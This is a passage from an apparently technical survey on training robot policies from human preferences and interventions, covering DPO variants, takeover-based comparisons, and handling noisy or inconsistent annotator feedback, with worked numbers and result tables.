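| Anything else | 20.0% | 7.6% | 70.3% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The policy with the lowest loss mostly does something no annotator judged, which could include driving the fork into the glass. This can happen because the two chunks are mostly alike. Both hold the fork level and approach the table at the same speed, so changes to the network that make one less likely tend to affect the other. The formula includes the starting policy's probabilities only for the two actions compared, so it does not directly restrain the probabilities of other actions.

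Diffusion-DPO allows this to an even greater degree. The network can always lower the loss by predicting the noise in rejected chunks less accurately, and its prediction error has no upper limit. Because the same network also generates nearby chunks, their quality suffers too.

A behaviour-cloning term gives the optimiser a reason to keep good actions likely:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\log(1+e^{-m})-\lambda\log\pi(A\mid o)$$

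In the table, the DPO loss falls by 0.24 between the last two columns, but the log-probability of the preferred action falls by 0.9. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.26 therefore gives the last column a higher total loss than the middle one. For a diffusion or flow policy, the ordinary training loss can serve as the cloning term. The forward KL penalty in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* works similarly because, apart from a constant, it is the cloning loss on the reference policy's own actions.

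The cloning term can use the preferred attempts or the original demonstrations. The demonstrations preserve more of the policy's skill, but also its old habits. If 90% of them pass the glass on the left, a strong cloning term will keep pulling the policy toward passing on the left.

Vatsa and colleagues' results on their obstacle task suggest this trade-off. They compared two relatives of DPO that drop the reference policy to save computation. With correct labels, CPO, which includes a cloning term, succeeded in 76% of runs, close to the starting policy's 78%, and took the preferred side in 69%. SimPO, which has no cloning term, dropped to 43% on both measures. Vatsa and colleagues' own method reached 88% on both, and they suspect that the cloning term limited CPO's performance. CPO and SimPO also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect.

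The problem is easy to detect during training by plotting either the log-probability of the preferred actions in held-out pairs or the noise-prediction error on those actions. The plot shows whether the margin is growing because the policy fits the preferred actions better.

### Folding clothes

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) compared several of these losses on real robots that folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. People supplied all the demonstrations by remote control. For each task, 60 demonstrations of the desired style counted as preferred and 60 of another style as rejected, without anyone comparing attempts. The starting policy had learned from 100 demonstrations of the third style.

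Besides Diffusion-DPO, they tested three variants:

- **RPO** compares each preferred example with every rejected one in the training batch and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike.
- **KTO** needs no pairs. It labels each example as good or bad and compares its log-ratio, or the substitute for it, with a baseline.
- **RKO**, their own method, is KTO with extra weight on good examples that resemble bad ones and on bad examples that resemble good ones.

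(The paper prints the prediction errors in the KTO and RKO losses with the opposite sign, which would reward a network for predicting the preferred examples badly.)

Each policy had ten runs per task and earned partial credit for each correct pick and place. A perfect fold scored 1. Averaging the nine tasks gives:

| Method | Average score | Tasks on which it scored below plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
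| Cloning the preferred demonstrations | 0.56 | n/a |
| DPO | 0.55 | 4 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 2 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.66 | 1 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 0 of 9 |

Moletta and colleagues write that the preference methods consistently outperformed cloning, but DPO, which is one of those methods, did not. RKO scored highest on four tasks, though its lead over KTO could be due to chance. Its lead over cloning is probably not due to chance, but part of it may come from additional data rather than the loss, because RKO also used the rejected demonstrations. RKO also started from a policy for the same garment, while the cloning baseline started from a policy for a separate folding task.

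Ordinary DPO may have done poorly here because each pair compared demonstrations of two folding styles, which contained many equally competent movements. Pushing the policy away from every movement in the rejected style could damage skills that both styles need. RKO, however, did worst of all the methods on one trouser task when it had only 20 preferred demonstrations, and the robot often strayed into unfamiliar positions.

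### Delivering food along a sidewalk

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the likelihood problem by splitting the decision into two steps. Its policy, FlowPilot, steers a delivery robot using a single camera. The policy first chooses from a fixed set of typical paths, called anchors, and a flow-matching network then refines the chosen path. The anchors have ordinary probabilities, so a DPO-style loss can raise the probability of the preferred anchor and lower that of the rejected one. A KL penalty keeps the anchor probabilities near those of the starting policy.

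The flow network learns to reproduce the preferred path but not to avoid the rejected one, because pushing a continuous policy away from an action could make training unstable and harm good actions nearby. The full loss also retains ordinary flow matching and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If both paths belong to the same anchor, however, the margin is zero and the preference loss has no effect, so the policy learns small corrections only through cloning.

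The pairs came from takeovers, with the corrected path marked as preferred and the policy's own path as rejected. A path-planning program took over in simulation, while a human operator did so in the real world, producing about 13,000 frames, or about 11 minutes at the camera's usual rate. The table gives simulated success rates over 300 trials for the standard robot and two robots with altered cameras and dynamics.

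| Method | Standard robot | First altered robot | Second altered robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 42% | 29% | 24% |
| Cloning on 265,000 frames | 22% | 27% | 28% |
| HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections | 31% | 27% | 23% |
| FlowPilot without the pull towards the starting policy | 29% | 21% | 26% |
| Full FlowPilot | 55% | 44% | 35% |

Without the pull towards the starting policy, FlowPilot did about as well as HG-DAgger, which used the same amount of takeover data. The preference loss was therefore not enough to produce the gain without this pull. The results on altered robots also show why success rate alone is not an adequate measure. On the second altered robot, the starting policy collided in 21% of trials and apparently ran out of time in about half. After training, it no longer ran out of time, but it collided in 49% of trials.

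On 16 real sidewalk routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres, takeovers per unit of distance fell by 52%, and the share of distance driven by the operator fell from 2.0% to 1.2%. These figures come from real human corrections, but the operator also decided when the robot needed help during the test.

### Direct training or a reward model

With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, DPO and reward learning followed by reinforcement learning would in theory produce the same policy. But DPO needs only the recorded comparisons and a frozen copy of the starting policy, so it avoids the millions of simulated steps that policy gradients can require. It also does not train the policy against a separate reward model, whose errors the policy could learn to exploit.

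Training the policy directly on comparisons does not remove reward errors, because the log-ratio is an implicit reward and a policy can learn a wrong one. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* describes a simulated four-legged robot trained with DPO whose implicit reward was far too high for some actions, which can lead the policy to choose them. In a two-dimensional toy problem from the same paper, policies trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a learned reward both drifted into regions without data, despite a KL penalty.

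A reward model can score recordings that no one has labelled. If annotators have compared 1,000 clips out of 100,000, the model can rank the other 99,000 so that the policy can train on all of them, whereas DPO learns only from the 1,000. Reinforcement learning also applies the KL penalty to whatever the new policy does, including behaviour that doesn't appear in the comparisons. DPO can make such behaviour more likely without its loss reflecting the change. Researchers can also use the reward model to train a different policy later, at least if new comparisons keep it accurate.

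The experiments on clothes, sidewalks and OpenVLA do not include a learned-reward baseline, so they can't show which approach makes better use of human time. PFM's comparison with reinforcement learning comes from other fields. On a task of writing favourable film reviews, a classifier gave the starting language model's reviews an average score of −0.36. The average rose to 0.64 with one pass of PFM, 2.02 with reinforcement learning and 2.75 with five passes of PFM. Text and robot actions are too different for this result to establish which approach is better for robots.

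Direct training makes the most sense when the robot can't practise much and the starting policy already produces the preferred behaviour some of the time. It is also much simpler with a token policy than with a diffusion or flow policy. A reward model is worth the extra stage when there are many unlabelled recordings or a good simulator. With either method, it helps to collect new comparisons of the updated policy's attempts. GRAPE's success rate rose with each round of new attempts, but by less each time.

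## Using human interventions as demonstrations and comparisons

In an intervention, a person takes control while the policy is running to prevent or repair a mistake. For example, a robot arm may be about to close its gripper a centimetre to one side of a fork when the operator steers it across. The recording shows what to do from that position, just as a demonstration would. Taking over also implies that the operator's action was better than the one the policy had planned, so the recording provides a comparison too. The delivery robot in the work of He and colleagues learned from pairs of this kind.

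A human intervention pairs the policy's action with the human's correction. Both actions start from the same observation, which suits methods like DPO. The pairs also come from situations that the policy reaches by itself and handles badly, which ordinary demonstrations rarely cover.

### From DAgger to takeovers

DAgger repeatedly runs the current policy, asks an expert for the right action in the situations it reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the policy by behavioral cloning. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that the robot carries out the expert's action only some of the time, so the expert gets less feedback and may give worse answers.

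HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a human operator full control. The operator watches, takes over when something looks wrong and hands control back when it is safe. The policy then clones the operator's actions but learns nothing from the plan that made the operator step in. Several newer methods try to use that plan as well.

### Pairing a takeover with the policy's own plan

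Tang and colleagues use takeovers to train a separate preference model, which then guides a frozen π0.5 policy. Their method, PreferenceFlow, works as follows for each task:

1. π0.5 trains on 50 demonstrations, and its parameters then stay fixed.
2. An operator supervises the robot and records 50 attempts that include takeovers. Each contains about two to five seconds of human control in total.
3. A program takes every run of ten consecutive human actions, which lasts a third of a second. It gives the frozen policy the observation from the start of that run, samples a chunk and keeps the first ten actions.
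4. The human chunk counts as the winner of each pair.
5. The preference model trains on these pairs and on the original demonstrations.

The ten-action runs overlap, so a three-second takeover of 90 actions yields 81 pairs. These pairs contain much less information than 81 separate corrections because neighbouring runs share nine actions.

The robot chunk in step 3 is a new sample that the operator never saw, and it may differ from what the robot was doing at the time. A policy that succeeds in 69% of attempts will sometimes sample a good chunk, which still gets the label "worse".

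The preference model gives each action in a chunk its own score, using π0.5's internal representation of the images, instruction and robot state, and averages the ten scores. Let $F(o,a)$ be that average, $A$ the human chunk and $B$ the robot's. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with a temperature $\tau$, which sets how large a difference in score counts as decisive:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=\log\big(1+e^{-(F(o,A)-F(o,B))/\tau}\big)$$

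#### Two limits on the slope

Guidance uses the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes as the action changes. The preference loss doesn't directly control this slope. Because the human chunk is preferred in every pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, and the slope can become very steep. The model can also produce a slope for routine actions that need no correction.

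Tang and colleagues add a penalty for each problem:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cap}}=\big[\max(0,\|\nabla_a F(o,a)\|-g_{\max})\big]^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{zero}}=\|\nabla_a F(o,a^E+\epsilon)\|^2$$

The cap applies to both chunks in an intervention pair. With $g_{\max}=2$, a slope of 5 adds 9 to the loss and a slope of 1.5 adds nothing. The zero-gradient penalty applies to demonstrated chunks $a^E$ with a little noise $\epsilon$ added. It flattens the score around these chunks, so guidance should fade when the policy already behaves like the demonstrator.

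#### Guiding the frozen policy

The preference model has only seen clean chunks, while the flow spends most of its time on noisy ones. At each sampling step, the program therefore estimates where the flow is heading and measures the slope there:

$$\hat a=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,o,t),\qquad x_{t+\delta}=x_t+\delta\big(v_\theta(x_t,o,t)+\lambda\nabla_{\hat a}F(o,\hat a)\big)$$

In the earlier wine glass example, a sample at 0.4 halfway through had a velocity of 0.53. The estimated endpoint is $0.4+0.5\times0.53\approx0.67$. If the score has a gradient of −1 there and $\lambda=1.5$, the guided velocity is −0.97, and the next sample is at 0.30 instead of 0.45.

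This update comes from Q-Guided Flow (QGF), a 2026 method that uses an estimate of future reward where PreferenceFlow uses a preference score. It only approximates the policy that exponential reweighting would give, and Tang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by experiment.

### Results on four insertion tasks

A Franka robot arm plugged in four kinds of connector, with 50 trials per task for each method:

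| Method | Ethernet | USB | SATA | Charger | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 66% | 70% | 68% | 72% | 69.0% |
| QGF | 74% | 74% | 80% | 76% | 76.0% |
| FlowDAgger | 78% | 80% | 76% | 80% | 78.5% |
| Cloning the interventions | 82% | 84% | 88% | 84% | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 90.5% |

Cloning the takeovers produced 15.5 of the 21.5 percentage points gained, so most of the benefit was available from imitating the human actions, without treating them as comparisons. PreferenceFlow added the other six points, or 12 more successes in 200 trials. The comparisons may not account for all of that gap, because the cloning baseline was fine-tuned only on takeovers, while the preference model also had the 50 demonstrations.

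The other baselines used different data or could use less of it. QGF learned from success and failure labels on 50 failed attempts and the 50 demonstrations. FlowDAgger learns which starting noise leads to the operator's actions, but it needs 50 uninterrupted human actions (1.7 seconds), so it had to skip shorter takeovers. Nobody tested training on 50 extra demonstrations, so it is unclear whether takeovers were a better use of the operator's time.

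#### What the ablations add

Tang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn. They tested the result at the original guidance strength and again after weakening the guidance until the robot moved stably.

| Training | Original strength | Reduced strength |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Without the gradient cap | 15% | 81% |
| Without the zero-gradient penalty | 5% | 74.5% |
| Preference loss only | Unstable | 69% |

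The last figure equals the frozen policy's mean, so guidance weak enough to be stable did not improve on it. Removing the zero-gradient penalty also removes the demonstrations from the preference model's training, so the table can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Success rose to 78.5% with 10 intervention episodes per task, 83.5% with 20, 87% with 30 and 89% with 40. The gain from each additional ten episodes shrank from 5 points to 2.

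Gradient guidance was optional. Sampling five chunks from the frozen policy and executing the one with the highest preference score succeeded in 92% of trials. The frozen policy was evidently already producing good chunks, and the preference model could pick them out. This method needs five samples for every decision but doesn't require tuning a guidance strength.

When Tang and colleagues randomly reversed labels, success fell to 63.5%, below the frozen policy, so the same guidance method with unreliable labels was worse than no guidance. The test doesn't rule out that the model learned to recognise how people move a controller. It could do well that way because the human action is preferred in every correctly labelled pair. Tang and colleagues suspect something like this happened when they let the model relate the ten actions to one another, which lowered success to 77%. Scoring the actions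 separately makes this shortcut harder.

### Other uses of the rejected behaviour

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) retrain the policy itself. They argue that real robots rarely produce proper pairs, because the arm can't return to the exact moment before a mistake. They therefore label the ten actions before each takeover "undesirable" and all other actions, human or robot, "desirable", then train with a version of the KTO loss, which needs no pairs.

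Their policy is OpenVLA, whose token probabilities hide how large an error is. A gripper position one bin away from the right one may be off by a millimetre and another by five centimetres, yet both are simply wrong tokens. Xia and colleagues correct for this with weights based on distance. If $w$ is an example's share of the total action error in a training batch, the weights are

$$\lambda_{\text{desirable}}=1-e^{-\beta_D w},\qquad \lambda_{\text{undesirable}}=e^{-\beta_U w}$$

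With both constants set to 10, a desirable action with 30% of the error gets a weight of 0.95, and one with 5% gets 0.39. Undesirable actions with the same shares of the error get 0.05 and 0.61, because a mistake the policy is still close to repeating matters more.

Fifty intervention trajectories per task raised average success on four simulated tasks from 40.5% to 48%. Ordinary KTO reached 43.5%, and the paper's version of DAgger reached 39%. On a real-robot insertion task, 20 trajectories raised success from 65% to 85%, while DAgger stayed at 65%. With the peg in new positions, success rose from 25% to 55%. Each real-robot figure comes from only 20 trials.

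Cloning helped a lot in Tang and colleagues' connector experiments but not at all in Xia and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that Xia and colleagues' DAgger baseline appears to clone whole intervention trajectories, including the policy's own mistakes, instead of only the human actions. The policies also differ, so neither result shows how well cloning works in general. Xia and colleagues tested only token policies and leave diffusion policies for future work.

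#### Spreading one correction over the next moments

If a car is drifting towards a barrier, the driver's correction would probably still be right if the car drifted a moment longer. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses this idea. Its program predicts the next ten steps, about one second, assuming the policy keeps repeating its current action, and draws the predicted path on the operator's screen. If the operator takes over, the program records a preference for the human action over the policy's action in the current state and in each of the first $L$ predicted states. The policy trains on these preferences and also clones the human actions.

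The best value of $L$ is a compromise. A short horizon covers few of the dangerous states, and a long one applies the correction where it no longer fits. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the human's performance and the policy's that reflects this:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi)=O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the training error, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the copied labels fit the later states, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how far the states in the comparisons are from those the policy visits. Increasing $L$ raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. In the driving simulator, four steps worked best.

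With real people supervising a simulated car, the method succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. Training took 12 minutes. The best earlier method tested reached 46% with 4,900 human steps. When a program acted as the expert, the full method reached 81%, cloning alone 42% and the comparison loss alone 4%, so the comparison loss was useful only when combined with cloning.

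All the experiments took place in simulation. Replacing the simulator's predictions with a simple model of the car's motion lowered success only from 81% to 78%, which is encouraging for real driving. Inserting a tight plug is a harder case, because repeating a correct two-millimetre move to the left at four successive moments could push the plug past the socket.

### Adding reinforcement learning

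Methods that only imitate corrections depend on the operator's skill. Reinforcement learning lets the robot keep improving between takeovers if it receives a signal showing whether the task succeeded. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined demonstrations, interventions and reinforcement learning for drones.

HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied a similar combination to dexterous tasks with real robot arms. It stores human corrections alongside the robot's own experience, trains a critic (a network that estimates future reward) on both, and uses the critic to improve the policy. Corrections influence the policy mainly as extra experience, and the method doesn't separately use the fact that the operator rejected an action.

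Physical Intelligence used the RECAP method to train π*0.6. RECAP needs a success or failure label for each attempt, but human interventions are optional. Its value network estimates the time left until success, expressed as a negative fraction of the longest attempt's length.

Suppose the longest attempt takes 300 steps and the estimate before a grasp is −0.50. If the estimate rises to −0.35 over the next 30 steps, the robot has made 0.15 of progress in 0.10 of the time, so its actions have an advantage of +0.05. If the robot fumbles and the estimate only reaches −0.48 in those 30 steps, the advantage is −0.08. The network can therefore identify good and bad actions in stretches where nobody intervened. Amin and colleagues report that the resulting policy made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

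#### When the reward leaves something out

A success signal can be correct but incomplete. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to press a bell. A sideways press also rings it, so a policy trained on success alone tended to slide across the top, which can tip the bell over. The operator's corrections added the missing requirement that the arm come down from above.

Their method stores the human action $a_p$ and the rejected robot action $a_w$ at every takeover. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, it pulls the policy's current action $\tilde a$ towards the first and away from the second:

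$$\mathcal L=g(o)\big(\|\tilde a-a_p\|-\|\tilde a-a_w\|\big)$$

The gate $g$ sets the strength of this pull. Its target is a logistic function of the critic's value for the human action minus its value for the policy's current action. The target is 0.73 when the critic values the human action 1 higher, 0.5 when it values the two equally, and 0.27 when it values the policy's action 1 higher.

Success receives a reward of 1 and everything else receives 0. If an attempt ends when it succeeds, value differences can hardly exceed 1, apart from a bonus the method gives for varied actions. The gate's target can then weaken the operator's influence by a factor of about 2.7 but can't remove it. On three real tasks, Mo and colleagues report strong success rates, with faster learning and substantially less human effort than earlier approaches.

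| Method | How it uses interventions | Reward or success signal |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Clones the human actions | None |
| PreferenceFlow | Trains a score that guides a frozen policy | None |
| Action Preference Optimization | Makes desirable actions likelier and undesirable ones less likely | None |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Clones, and compares actions at predicted states | None, but it needs a motion predictor |
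| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the data for the critic | A reward during training |
| RECAP | Adds them to the data for the value network and the policy | A success or failure label for every attempt |
| OHP-RL | Trains the critic and pulls the policy towards the human action | An image classifier that detects success |

### Late takeovers

If the operator waits until the robot arm is about to hit the glass, the policy learns to dodge at the last moment but may never learn to avoid drifting towards the glass. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delayed intervention on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert and equal amounts of expert data. HG-DAgger's reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

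Delay can also reverse labels. Xia and colleagues recorded their real demonstrations at 20 actions a second, so the ten actions they label undesirable cover half a second. If the operator reacts one second after the mistake, the mistake falls outside that window and gets the label "desirable".

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues ask the operator to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash. These ratings can be used to rank clips. Suppose one clip ended in a takeover by an operator who tolerated errors up to level 3, and another ran without a takeover under an operator who tolerated only level 2. The first clip must contain more error. If the levels were reversed, the ranking would be unclear, so the method would not use the pair. A model trained on these rankings learns a penalty for each action, and the policy learns to avoid actions with high penalties as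 well as to copy the operator.

With human operators in a highway simulator, HG-DAgger crashed or left the road in 85% of drives, and the new method did so in 34%. Part of the gain came from extra drives that nobody supervised; without them, the new method failed in 50% of drives. Failures rose to 58% when training used the delay level the operator was supposed to aim for instead of the level reported afterwards, so accurate delay labels matter. The improvement was smaller on two other driving tasks.

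### Corrections that aren't improvements

Operators also interrupt plans that would have worked, or correct them clumsily. PreferenceFlow's pairs favour the human partly because the operator can react to new images during the ten actions, while the robot's sampled chunk depends only on the first observation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that longer windows would make the comparisons noisier.

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the human action as roughly right and sets the tolerance according to its distance from the robot's rejected action. If the two actions are four centimetres apart and the chosen ratio is one half, any action within two centimetres of the human's is acceptable. The diffusion policy samples action chunks inside this region and trains on them.

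| Training method | Accurate corrections | Noisy corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the corrections | 88% | 71% |
| Cloning plus a DPO loss | 69% | 62% |
| Tolerance region | 92% | 87% |

These are average success rates over four simulated tasks, with a program as the teacher. Adding a DPO loss made cloning worse even when the corrections were accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that ranking two chunks leaves the rest of a large action space almost unconstrained, which is similar to how DPO can make both actions less likely. Neither cloning nor the tolerance method succeeded in any of 40 trials on the hardest version of a real pushing task after 50 demonstrations. After 40 more episodes with corrections, cloning succeeded in 23 trials and the tolerance method in 35.

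Where a failure would do no harm, a simple test can show whether an operator intervenes too readily. The operator announces each time they intend to take over, but lets the policy continue in a random fifth of those cases. If the policy usually recovers, many of the recorded comparisons probably have the wrong winner.

### The cost of watching

Someone has to watch the robot between takeovers, and the watching time per takeover grows as the policy improves. Suppose each attempt takes a minute, including the reset. Collecting 50 episodes with takeovers takes about 2.8 hours if 30% of attempts need one, but nearly 17 hours if only 5% do, with most of that time spent watching attempts that need no takeover.

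None of these experiments measures fatigue directly, but Zhu and colleagues saw its likely effects. Their operators sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover. Cai and colleagues display the car's predicted path, which is meant to make watching easier because the operator doesn't have to imagine where the car is heading. Short shifts would be a sensible precaution. It would also be sensible to record the time since the operator's last break at each takeover, so that analysts can later check whether delays grow.

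### Taking over or comparing afterwards

In one of the few tests relevant to this choice, Zhu and colleagues kept the same interventions and added 2,200 comparisons of clips, about as many as there were takeovers on the highway task. The failure rate on that task fell only from 85% to 83%, whereas it was 50% when they used delay labels without the unsupervised drives. On a roundabout, the comparisons helped somewhat more, raising task completion from 61% to 65%. These results suggest getting as much as possible from existing takeovers before asking people to watch clips, but they don't show how well comparisons would work without takeovers.

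When a person has to stand beside the robot anyway, for example because it works near glass, interventions are the better use of their time. They suit mistakes that the operator can see in time and fix with a short correction, such as a misaligned plug. The policy also has to get close to success by itself. If the arm never reaches the socket, the operator loses time waiting and then has to demonstrate the whole task.

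Comparisons make more sense when the quality of an attempt becomes clear only at the end, as with the total time or the look of a finished table. They also work when the robot moves too fast for anyone to react. If recordings already exist, an annotator who needs five seconds per answer could compare about 2,000 pairs in the 2.8 hours an operator would spend collecting 50 takeover episodes.

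## Handling wrong and inconsistent human feedback

A learner can misread an annotator's answer for four different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | Example | Effect of collecting more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Two clips show almost the same path past the wine glass, and the annotator picks one at random | Shows that the clips are about equal |
| Slip | The annotator prefers the left clip but presses the key for the right one | Outvotes the mistake |
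| Wrong model of the judgement | The learner assumes that people add up reward, but the annotator judges whether the arm is heading the right way | Makes the learner more confident in a wrong reward |
| Different wishes | One person wants the table laid quickly, another wants it laid quietly | Reveals a split that no single reward can fit |

The Bradley–Terry model accounts for near-ties, because it gives each of two equally good clips a 50% chance of being preferred. It does not account for accidental rating errors, which can happen however large the difference in quality between the clips.

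### How often annotators are wrong

Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their contractors' answers. They also tested the simulated annotator at various error rates, and rates in this range had little effect on scores in most games. Montezuma's Revenge was the exception, with significantly lower scores, probably because so few of its comparisons are informative.

The contractors' attempts to help also harmed training. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and it got stuck in repetitive behaviour. Asking a contractor the same question twice would not reveal this problem, because someone who consistently applies a misleading rule gives the same answer both times.

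Recent robot studies show similar levels of disagreement. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators chose the better-executed of two robot videos for 200 pairs in each of two settings. All three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. If every pair had a right answer and the annotators made independent errors, each would be wrong about 7% to 8% of the time. But in a third of the pairs, one video showed a success and the other a failure, which should be easy to judge. If the annotators always agreed on those pairs, their error rate on the rest would be 11% to 12%.

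People agree more often when they only have to judge whether an attempt succeeded. For *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 1,000 robot attempts as successes or failures and matched the first on 95.4% of them. Under the same assumptions, each annotator would be wrong about 2.4% of the time.

Near-ties account for some of the disagreement in comparisons. *HandWorldBench* (2026) compares an automatic score with people's choices between generated videos of hands. The two agreed on 88.9% of pairs with a large gap in score, but on only 73.7% of pairs with a small one. The question asked also matters, since people picked different videos for visual quality and for overall performance 38.7% of the time.

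*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports much higher figures. On two datasets in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, people's answers contradicted the task's reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons. The paper calls this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, the annotators were judging something that the reward doesn't measure.

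Disagreement with a reward function is a poor measure of human error because people can see faults that the function leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar rewards.

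### Allowing for slips in the loss

The simplest correction mixes the predicted preference with a constant error rate. Ibarz and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model gives the chosen clip a probability $P$, the loss uses

$$P_e=0.9P+0.05$$

instead. This value is never below 5%, so one answer can add at most 3.0 to the loss. The table shows the effect on the loss and on its slope, which is how strongly an answer pushes the two clips' scores apart.

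| Predicted probability of the recorded answer | Loss, uncorrected | Loss, corrected | Push, uncorrected | Push, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The correction treats the answers that contradict the model most as probable mistakes and largely ignores them. Without it, these answers would have the greatest influence on the model. This is reasonable if the model has already learned from many good answers. If the model is confidently wrong, however, the correction reduces the influence of the answers that could correct its errors.

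The correction also keeps mistaken answers from shrinking large score differences. Suppose people choose the wrong clip 5% of the time even when the right choice is obvious. The uncorrected model fits these answers best with a score difference of 2.9, however much better one clip is. The corrected model can learn a larger difference and still predict that 5% of answers will be wrong.

The assumption that the error rate is the same for every annotator and every pair is unlikely to be true. Researchers can check it by repeating some clear-cut questions later in the session. An annotator who errs independently 5% of the time will contradict an earlier answer on 9.5% of the repeated questions on average, and one who errs 10% of the time will do so on 18%.

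### Repeating a question or asking a new one

If three people each have an independent 10% chance of error, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the two extra answers could have covered two new pairs. A single answer with a 10% error rate carries at most 0.53 bits, and a majority of three carries at most 0.82. With a budget of 3,000 answers, the options are:

| Approach | Pairs covered | Error rate | Information, at most |
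|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per pair | 3,000 | 10% | 1,590 bits |
| Two answers, and a third if they differ | 1,376 | 2.8% | 1,120 bits |
| Three answers per pair | 1,000 | 2.8% | 820 bits |

New pairs are better when there are plenty of existing clips to compare. Repeating a question about the same pair can be better when clips take a lot of robot time to record. In the earlier fork example, an hour on the robot produces 30 pairs of new attempts. One answer per pair gives at most 16 bits in total, and the majority of three answers per pair gives at most 24.

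Collecting several labels for the same item is also worthwhile for measuring error rates and for test sets, where a wrong label could make a good policy look bad. But repetition removes only independent errors. If three contractors all wrongly penalize a character's death, their labels will agree and still mislead the learner.

Evidence from quality ratings suggests that averaging the scores of a few people is enough to get reliable ratings. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot episodes from 1 to 10. A single expert's scores had a reliability of 0.88, and the average of all ten had a reliability of 0.99. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 robot videos, and the correlation between individual raters was 0.82. From that correlation, the standard formula for averaged ratings predicts a reliability of 0.90 for two raters and 0.93 for three. It also predicts that adding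 a ninth rater to the eight would raise reliability by only 0.003.

### Judging by regret

Even when an annotator makes no mistakes, a learner can infer the wrong reward if it is built on a wrong model of how people choose. Most reward models are based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

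Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual preference model predicts a 50% chance of either answer, but most people would probably choose A.

In a task without randomness, regret compares the best total available at the start of the clip with what the robot earned plus the best total still available at the end:

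$$\text{regret}=V^*(o_{\text{start}})-\big[R+V^*(o_{\text{end}})\big]$$

The best possible total reward from the start is −5. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in reward, it gives a 98% chance that the annotator prefers A. Contrastive preference learning scores clips by their summed advantage, which is the negative of regret.

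Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret would always identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, while answers based on total reward may not. For example, a safe action earns nothing, and a risky one is equally likely to win 11 points or lose 10. An annotator who judges only outcomes, and never errs, prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. The risky action is better on average, but the answers would be the same if the win were worth only 9 points, which would make the safe action better.

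#### The evidence from people

Knox and colleagues recruited people online, taught them the rules of a delivery game (including the financial value of every outcome), and asked them to compare short clips of a van on a grid. They excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The average loss in predicting these answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model did well. The typical probability given to the recorded answer was about 57% for regret and 54% for total reward.

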